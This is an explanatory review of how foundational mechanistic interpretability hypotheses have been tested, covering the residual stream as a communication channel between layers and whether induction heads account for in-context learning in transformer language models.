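# Which foundational interpretability hypotheses have been tested, and what the tests found

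## What are the founding claims, and what counts as a test of one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by describing the computation inside them. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network recognises a dog or completes a sentence. Researchers can read and alter every number in the network and still not know what they are for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell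 of the body. They define the field by the explanations it seeks, which are causal accounts of what happens inside a network, precise enough that an experiment could prove them false.

Interpretability researchers have built their methods around a few general claims about how networks store and process information, most of them proposed between 2020 and 2023. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the field's core hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven" in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues had already complained in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers commonly treat hypotheses as conclusions.

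### How a transformer computes

Most of the claims concern the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

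Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. If h stands for the residual stream on entering a layer, the layer performs two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually came next.

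The term Attn(h) is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads working in parallel. Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors computed for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's position. The head then copies a weighted mixture of information from these positions into the current one.

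An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron.

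An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A direction in activation space is a fixed set of weights for summing those numbers into one value. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with all the weight on one number. Neurons are natural units to examine in an MLP layer because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Nothing in the residual stream singles out individual numbers this way, because one could rotate the whole space, along with all the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior.

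### The claims and where they came from

The oldest claims come from research on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote *Zoom In* after spending thousands of hours studying the neurons of vision networks, chiefly InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. They also proposed that weights connect features into circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out recognisable algorithms, and that analogous features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. They described these claims as "deliberately speculative" and recalled that one of Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, from 1839, turned out to be badly wrong.

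Their essay also described an obstacle to reading circuits off the weights: some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept, while monosemantic neurons respond to only one. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which makes the circuit very hard to read.

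Researchers at Anthropic extended the programme to language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel through which all layers exchange information. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might produce most in-context learning in large models, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from information earlier in the same text, without any change to its weights. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

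*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. It argued that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the features lie in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear faintly active too. The argument builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that some features (the weak version) or all features (the strong version) are directions.

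If superposition hides the features, a method might recover them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They extracted 4,096 dictionary entries, now usually called latents, from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They argued that the typical latent is interpretable and that latents are more monosemantic than neurons. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are only "a convenient post-hoc description".

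### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may never use it.

To find out what a network uses, researchers change the computation while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on another input. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" as an example. A researcher copies one activation from the Italian run into the French one, and if the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation helps distinguish the two countries. The experiment doesn't show which activations carry information common to both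 prompts, such as that the answer must be a city.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output, for instance to make it refuse more or fewer requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### Five kinds of evidence

When a claim follows from the design of the network, it can be proved without an experiment. Because each layer makes the two additions described above, the residual stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. More often, an argument shows only that something is possible. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition is therefore geometrically possible, but whether training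 produces it remains an open question.

A toy model can answer that question for a simple case, because researchers train it on artificial data whose features they already know. In the superposition paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. The network compresses the input x to h = Wx and rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Training penalized errors on important features more heavily. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. The experiment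 cannot show that language models resemble the toy model, and Elhage and colleagues found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Observational tests study a real trained network without changing it. Olah and colleagues rotated images that excited a curve-detecting neuron and found that it gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started. Probes are also observational, as are findings that two quantities rise together during training. All of this evidence is correlational, and the choice of examples can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Google's language model BERT in which people gave very different meanings to the same directions, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

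In an intervention, researchers change something and check the result against a prediction, usually through ablation, patching or steering. Olah and colleagues also put the curve detectors through a more demanding test. They set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the replacement behaved much like the original. An intervention can show that a component makes a difference in that network and on those inputs. But ablation may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, in which case the damage is partly due to those unusual activations. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, so a small effect does not prove that the component did nothing. Matching outputs do not establish how the network reached them either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from those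 that also match its intermediate steps, and only the latter describe the mechanism.

A null baseline provides the comparison that the other four kinds usually lack. It is the score a method reaches where the claimed structure is absent, for example on random directions or untrained weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all induction heads in three language models that had to predict artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and dropped sharply but stayed above chance in the one with 3 billion. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads barely changed accuracy. Without that control, the drop might have meant only that models break when they lose many heads. With it, the result ties in-context learning on this artificial task to induction heads in particular.

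Comparison with a baseline can also weaken a finding. Sharkey and colleagues note that people often find a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction when they look at the inputs that activate it most. A plausible meaning is therefore poor evidence that a direction is one of the network's own units.

A test of superposition also has to distinguish it from rival hypotheses. Counting polysemantic neurons cannot do this, because superposition would lead us to expect them but they have other possible causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) suggests that features might lie at right angles to one another without lining up with neurons, or that noise during training might spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues calculate an example in which a single neuron either fires or does not, and four equally common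 features, never present together, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours a polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

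The founding papers relied on different kinds of evidence, and few of them on comparison.

| Claim | Source | Main evidence offered at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions | Olah and colleagues, March 2020; developed by Elhage and colleagues, September 2022 | Observation and intervention in a vision network; argument |
| Features form circuits that people can understand | Olah and colleagues, March 2020 | Observation of weights; a hand-built replacement |
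| Different networks form analogous features and circuits | Olah and colleagues, March 2020 | Observation of a few low-level features in several vision networks |
| The residual stream is a communication channel | Elhage and colleagues, December 2021 | Argument from the architecture; observation of very small models |
| Induction heads produce most in-context learning | Olsson and colleagues, March 2022 | Intervention in small models; mostly correlation in large ones |
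| Networks store more features than they have dimensions | Elhage and colleagues, September 2022 | Toy model; argument |
| Sparse autoencoders find features with one meaning | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Observation of a one-layer transformer, including the latents' effects on its output |

### Wordings and outcomes

No single score fits any of these claims, because each has weaker and stronger versions. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the claim that they contribute the majority of it. For small models without MLP layers, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, it was still strong for "some" but medium for "the majority". For large models it was medium for both, and purely correlational for "the majority". Someone who cites the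 paper to say that induction heads explain in-context learning could mean either claim, about any of these three kinds of model.

What counts as a test also depends on how a claim is worded. The same experiments can confirm that some features are directions and refute the claim that all are, because one good example is enough to establish the first and one good counterexample is enough to refute the second. Claims can also become stronger as they are retold. Olah and colleagues wrote that the circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features but could be much larger, which is much more cautious than the later slogan that behaviours come from small circuits.

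Even the word "feature" is defined in different ways. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they weren't strongly committed to it. Barez and colleagues require that a feature have a causal effect on behaviour related to its concept. A successful probe could be enough to identify a feature defined as an understandable property, but it wouldn't be enough under the causal definition.

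Once the wording is fixed, five outcomes cover the possible results:

- Confirmed: a proof, or tests against a suitable baseline, support the wording as it stands, and no test of similar strength contradicts it. If the wording asserts that a component causes a behaviour, the tests must include interventions.
- Confirmed in a narrower form: the tests support a more limited statement, for example one about fewer concepts, smaller models or simpler tasks.
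- Mixed: tests of similar strength disagree about the same wording.
- Refuted as stated: a sound counterexample or a direct test contradicts the wording, even if a weaker one survives.
- Untested: nobody has run a test that could have counted against the wording in the kind of network it covers. A claim about language models that rests only on a toy model or a plausible argument belongs here.

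## Is the residual stream a communication channel between layers?

Elhage and colleagues called the residual stream a communication channel in their 2021 framework. This claim combines a fact about the transformer's design with a hypothesis about trained models. By design, whatever one component adds to the stream is available to every later component. The hypothesis is that training produces specific connections, which the design does not guarantee. For example, a head in layer 2 might add something that one particular head in layer 9 uses. Barez and colleagues leave the claim out of their list of the field's core hypotheses, perhaps because the part guaranteed by design makes the rest look settled.

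### What the design guarantees

The residual stream at any layer is the unweighted sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector), the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP blocks, and, in some models such as GPT-2, a position vector. This is true whether each layer runs attention before the MLP, as in GPT-2, or runs both on the same input, as in the Pythia models.

Components read the stream by multiplying it by their input weights and write to it by adding a vector. Suppose a neuron with activation a adds the vector a·w to the stream, and a neuron in a later layer has input weights r. The earlier neuron then contributes a(r·w) to the later neuron's input. The number r·w depends only on the weights. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, because they act like a direct connection between components that may be many layers apart. The virtual weights between two whole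 layers form a matrix, which is the product of the later layer's input weights and the earlier layer's output weights. If w and r are perpendicular, the virtual weight is zero and the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one.

A wide stream has room for many such connections in different directions, but many neurons have to share it. In a 50-layer model with four neurons per stream dimension in every layer, the neurons in each half of the model outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one.

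An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues that people infer too much from the fact that layers add their outputs to the stream. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at some layer, the stream at a later layer does not equal its old value plus v, or plus some simple function of v, because every layer in between receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. The note adds that even the activations of a network without residual connections are a sum of layer outputs, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the others. This comparison understates what residual connections contribute, since the nonzero weights on distant layers are what make virtual weights possible. The note is still right that additivity does not justify steering or the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to the stream at a middle layer, so both methods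 need evidence that they work.

### Measuring a connection from the weights

For attention heads, the counterpart of r·w involves two matrices. W_QK determines how well any two positions match, and so where the head attends. W_OV turns what the head reads at one position into what it writes at another. An earlier head's output can enter a later head's keys, its queries, or the content that it copies, and Elhage and colleagues call these cases K-, Q- and V-composition. Their composition score for the first is

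‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

with W_QK from the later head and W_OV from the earlier one. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices keeps heads with large weights from scoring highly whatever their directions.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" applied its composition score to a two-layer model and initially reported significant composition with only one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. A later correction reported that a software bug had caused a different quantity to be computed, one that responded strongly to the wiring of induction heads and filtered out other composition. The corrected diagram keeps the original connection and adds others. For example, two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

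Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, generalised the score to any component that writes and any later one that reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the writer's output matrix and R is the reader's input matrix. For two neurons, these are single vectors w and r, and C is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. For larger components, C² is an average of the squared cosines between the writer's directions and the reader's, with more weight on the directions that each uses strongly. C reaches 1 only if both use the same single direction. A writer and a reader that both use all directions equally score no better than chance, even though the reader receives everything the writer writes. C therefore measures how selectively two components are aligned, not how much information could pass between them.

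The chance level of C² is 1/d, the average squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions. If the axes are rotated so that the fixed direction is the first axis, the squared cosine is the square of the random direction's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. A weighted average of such squared cosines also averages 1/d, so the baseline is the same for heads, neurons and embeddings. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so C² averages 1/768, or about 0.0013, by chance, and a typical chance value of C is about 0.036.

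### What the map shows

Wang computed C for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. GPT-2 small alone had 633 million pairs. In each model, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs lay more than two standard deviations from chance, and many of these were less aligned than chance. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of head pairs were above chance for K-composition and 34 per cent were below. For V-composition, 25 per cent were above and 65 per cent were below.

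Training produces this pattern. In randomly initialised models, only 2 to 3 per cent of pairs fell outside the range on either side. In the two Pythia models with public training checkpoints that Wang examined, 61 to 84 per cent of pairs were above chance for K- and Q-composition after 1,000 steps. Most of the below-chance alignment developed later.

But random orientation is a weak baseline, because if many heads use the same few directions, most pairs will align better than chance even when no information passes specifically between the two. Wang therefore set a stricter standard for a connection, comparing each pair with others of the same kind and the same distance apart. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates passed, or just under 4 per cent. These connections often span many layers. About 6 per cent of head pairs one layer apart had at least one, compared with 14 per cent of pairs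 ten layers apart.

Most pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small have about the cosine similarity expected by chance, but a small minority are much more closely aligned. Only 14 of the 623 million pairs would be expected to have a cosine of 0.2 or more by chance, but 140,927 do. Pairs with cosines of at least 0.5 also tend to be active together on ordinary text. Their activations have a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

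### From possible channels to used ones

None of these figures shows that anything travels along a connection when the model runs. Wang describes the map as charting "potential connectivity, not traffic". Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) demonstrated how much the two can differ in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, then measured how removing particular virtual weights changed its loss. For the input token "IN", as in ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest virtual weight leading directly to the output favours "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It exists because about 17 million weights between input and output tokens have to pass through 256 dimensions, so the model cannot set them all independently.

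Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to pieces of Chinese characters and improved predictions. Across the whole model, however, a weight's size was a poor guide to its importance. Turner and colleagues instead ranked the virtual weights by their estimated effect on the output. Removing the 70 per cent with the least estimated effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), which was far better than the result of removing the smallest weights.

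Wang checked the map with two kinds of intervention. The first targeted a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small that a clustering algorithm had picked out from the connections alone. The group included all five heads that Wang had separately identified as induction heads from their behaviour. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the copy only by looking back at the original, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures copying. Replacing the outputs of the 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7 per cent of this drop. Doing the same to random sets of heads, matched in number and layer, removed a median of 1.9 per cent, and doing it to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 per cent.

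The clustering therefore found heads that matter for copying, including some that a search for induction heads misses. The experiment disabled whole heads, so it cannot show whether the connections between them carried the relevant information. The results are less clear in larger models. The corresponding group in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many to form a separate control set with the same number of heads in each layer.

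The other intervention removed directions from the stream and left every head in place. Wang pooled the input and output matrices of all heads with the embedding and output matrices, and found the ten directions that these matrices used most. Wang then chose the two most strongly associated with a token's position compared with its identity, reasoning that copying requires the model to track positions. The deletion replaces the stream x with x − VVᵀx before every layer and before the final output, where V is the matrix whose columns are these two directions. The table gives the share of copying lost and, after the slash, the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats. The comparison method, activation PCA, selects the two directions along which the stream varies most.

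| Model | Wang's two directions | Activation PCA | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

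Deleting two directions out of hundreds or thousands removed 82 to 96 per cent of copying in each of six models. A seventh, GPT-Neo, is excluded because deleting even two random directions removed 60 to 98 per cent of its copying. In GPT-2 small, the damage was fairly specific to copying. The loss on the first block rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, while the loss on the repeat rose from 0.25 to 11.89.

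The Pythia results are much harder to interpret. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so after a rise of 8 or 9 nats the model has more or less stopped predicting text, and its failure to copy is only part of that. Even in GPT-2, the deletion shows that copying depends on two directions that many heads use. This is good evidence for a shared signal, probably about position, but little evidence about private channels between particular heads.

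Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) came closer to identifying a specific channel in *Talking Heads*. They studied how GPT-2 picks an item from a list in its prompt, and found that earlier heads mark items in a subspace of a few dimensions, which later heads read. Moving the activations through a three-dimensional subspace changed which position in the list the model selected. The subspace's small size also explained why the model had trouble retrieving the right item from long lists, which crowded the available space. By splitting each head's matrix into its separate directions, they could predict known interactions between distant heads from the weights. Edits based on this mechanism often improved accuracy on their list task by more than 20 per cent. They thus found evidence of a channel in the weights and confirmed through interventions that the model used it, though only for a narrow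 family of tasks in small models.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, also tested the idea by building a channel. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and found that it used only about a quarter of the stream's width, the same quarter at every depth, so a randomly drawn direction was mostly unused. Oskin then installed an attention head that marks a chosen token along such a direction, and a neuron two layers above that reads the mark. Together they made an edit to the model take effect only where the chosen token had occurred earlier in the text. Oskin also controlled, from two layers below, a neuron that the model had learned in training, and 86 per cent of the effect passed through that neuron. These experiments show that the stream can carry a signal from one component to a specific later one, past the layers in between, but not how often training creates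 such signals.

### Complications

Each component reads the residual stream after layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and rescales each coordinate by a learned amount. The subtraction and rescaling are the same for every input, so researchers can merge them into the weights, as Elhage and colleagues and Wang do. The division depends on the whole vector, so if one component makes a large addition to the stream, every other contribution shrinks by the same factor when the next layer reads it. This preserves the relative sizes of the contributions for a single component reading at one position, but it complicates comparisons across positions and along paths through several layers.

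Information written to the stream may also not last. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that it stays there until some layer removes it, and they saw hints of components doing so. Some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they would subtract what they had just read. Oskin found that an addition made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the final output, while one made in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. The information may persist for longer than this suggests, because the lowest two layers appear to move the identity of the current token into other directions. Oskin also found that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of what it received, regardless of which token comes next. This suggests that most writing maintains the stream and a smaller part carries specific messages.

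The framework predicts that individual coordinates have no special role, because rotating the stream and its matrices together changes nothing. This prediction failed in trained models, where a few coordinates take very large values. Coordinates 138 and 447 stand out in GPT-2 small. When Wang deleted only these two, the model lost 57.5 per cent of its copying and its loss on ordinary text rose by 4.2 nats. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the cause, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it treats the existing coordinates differently from rotated ones. Training therefore lacks the symmetry of the finished model's arithmetic. The large coordinates can also mislead researchers. In five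 of the six models in the table, the main direction found by activation PCA almost coincided with them.

Experiments on whole layers also cast doubt on whether each layer depends on precise messages from the layers just before it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. They found that layers in the second half contributed much less to the stream than those in the first half, and that skipping them had much less effect on later computation. They also found no evidence that models used additional depth to combine intermediate results when answering questions that require several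 steps of reasoning.

A shared sum makes this robustness possible, because deleting a layer removes one term and leaves the others available. The results are more consistent with many layers making small, fairly independent adjustments to a common vector than with layers passing messages along long chains, at least in the later half of a model. Specific channels could still exist, because later layers may compensate for a deleted layer, and a connection can be essential for copying or list retrieval but hardly affect average accuracy.

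Some recent architectures no longer use a plain sum of layer outputs. Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed *Hyper-Connections*, which replaces the single stream with several parallel ones and learns how to mix them at each layer. Researchers at DeepSeek found that repeated mixing could make large models unstable to train, so in *mHC* (2025) they required the mixing weights to be non-negative and to sum to one across every row and column. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), from the developers of the Kimi models, each layer takes a weighted combination of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. In these designs, a virtual weight between distant layers must include all the mixing in between, so it depends on the input whenever the mixing does.

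### Outcomes

| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In a standard transformer, the stream at any layer is the exact sum of the embeddings and all earlier outputs | Proof from the design | Confirmed |
| Components pass specific information to particular later components through a few directions | Interventions with copying, list tasks and installed components, mostly in small models | Confirmed in a narrower form |
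| A large virtual weight means that the model makes use of the connection | Removal of individual virtual weights in a one-layer model | Refuted as stated |
| No coordinate of the stream has a special role in a trained model | Observation and deletion of unusually large coordinates | Refuted as stated |
| Specific channels account for most of what layers exchange in large models | None | Untested |

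## Do induction heads exist, and do they explain in-context learning?

Induction heads copy repeated text by using what an earlier head has written to the residual stream. They became one of the best-known findings in interpretability because Olsson and colleagues proposed that they might also produce most in-context learning in large models. There is strong evidence that these heads exist and cause models to copy repeated text. Most later tests provide evidence against the broader proposal, at least when in-context learning means learning a task from examples.

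### The two-head mechanism

For example, a model might be given the text "The cat sat. The cat", where each word is one token and so is the full stop. The positions run from 1 ("The") to 6 (the second "cat"), and the model has to predict the token at position 7.

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about the previous token into the current position. At position 3, where the token is "sat", the head adds a vector that encodes "cat" as the preceding token.

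In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at position 6 from the current token, "cat". Its key matrix reads the directions the previous-token head writes to, so the key at position 3 contains the information about "cat" and matches the query. The head therefore attends to "sat", the token that followed "cat" earlier, and copies it into position 6, which raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

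The same weights work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The mechanism needs at least two layers, because a key in the first layer holds information only about its own token.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. There, an earlier head at the second "cat" attends to the first "cat" and copies its position, 2. The induction head adds one and attends to position 3. The behaviour is the same, but the earlier head passes on a position instead of a token.

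### Finding induction heads

Reading the mechanism from the weights is practical only in very small models. For larger ones, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying).

The induction score, or prefix-matching score, measures how much attention a head gives to the right place. For a sequence of N tokens followed by an exact copy, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it as

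I = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j when it processes position i. With N = 5, the score averages the attention from position 6 to position 2, from 7 to 3, from 8 to 4 and from 9 to 5. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.14 here, and less than 0.001 with N = 1,000.

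Trained models contain heads that score far above any such baseline. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with one billion weights and 128 attention heads. Before training, its highest-scoring head reached 0.076. During training, 12 heads rose above 0.8. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that about 3 per cent of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. Researchers have found such heads in every major family of open models they have examined, so induction heads are a favourite example of universality.

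The score measures only where a head attends, which is half of the definition. A head can attend to the right token and then lower its probability. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that do this in their models with more than 16 layers, and two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model also lowered the correct token's probability. In most later experiments, researchers choose heads by the score alone, so some of the "induction heads" they remove probably do not copy.

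### The case for the broad claim

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. They sometimes subtracted in the other order, which only changes the sign. A score of 0.4 nats means the model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 is about 1.5.

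They trained or analysed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights, and followed the score through training. In models with at least two layers, it stayed below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall training loss. A one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads in the usual way, showed neither the bump nor much in-context learning.

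Predictions for single tokens changed as expected from copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing repeats of "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This match in timing was the first of six arguments Olsson and colleagues made, and they graded the strength of each. Their grades for large models are much more modest than the paper's reputation suggests.

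| Argument | Grade for "the majority", large models |
|---|---|
| Induction heads and most in-context learning appear in the same short window | Medium, correlational |
| A change of architecture that makes induction heads easier to form brings the jump forward | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning | No grade: no ablations in large models |
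| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should improve predictions and could extend to abstract patterns | No grade |
| Small and large models look alike in all these measurements | Analogy |

The change of architecture was an ingenious test. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key of the current token with the key of the token before it:

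k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

with a share s between 0 and 1 that the model learned in training. A key can then contain the previous token without any help from an earlier head, so even one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did show the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. The result is good evidence that access to the previous token is what small models lack before the jump. Larger models could still use further mechanisms that need the same information.

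The ablations were the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training. In models with MLP layers, the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers may produce in-context learning jointly.

Olsson and colleagues gave three examples of more abstract behaviour from a 40-layer model. When a sentence was repeated in another language, one head attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word. Another head received lines such as "June grape: 1" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When predicting the number, it gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also met the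 strict definition of an induction head on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads follow a looser rule than exact copying: they find something similar to the current token and predict something similar to what followed it. Three chosen examples show that this can happen, but not how much in-context learning works this way.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of the argument from timing. The jump might mark the point at which a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that appear together, and the others might account for much of the in-context learning in large models. The study also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so "the same window" is fairly imprecise for those models.

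### Copying repeated text

Experiments on larger models have since confirmed that induction heads contribute to copying, but found that no small group of them is responsible for all of it. Besides removing the large cluster of heads described in the previous section, Wang separately removed only the five highest-scoring induction heads from each of seven models. This eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the advantage the models gained from repetition. In four models, removing either the five heads or the rest of their cluster reduced this advantage, but the two losses added up to much more than the loss from removing the whole cluster at once. Copying in these models seems to need many heads working together, so percentages from separate ablations do not measure each group's share of the copying.

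The effect of removing a single head is hard to interpret. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) removed the top induction head from each of eight small models. The effect was significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP from the same layer did comparable or greater damage. These results are evidence against the view that one head carries the behaviour. They are weaker evidence about induction heads as a group, because GPT-2 small has at least five, and an MLP layer is a much larger component than one head.

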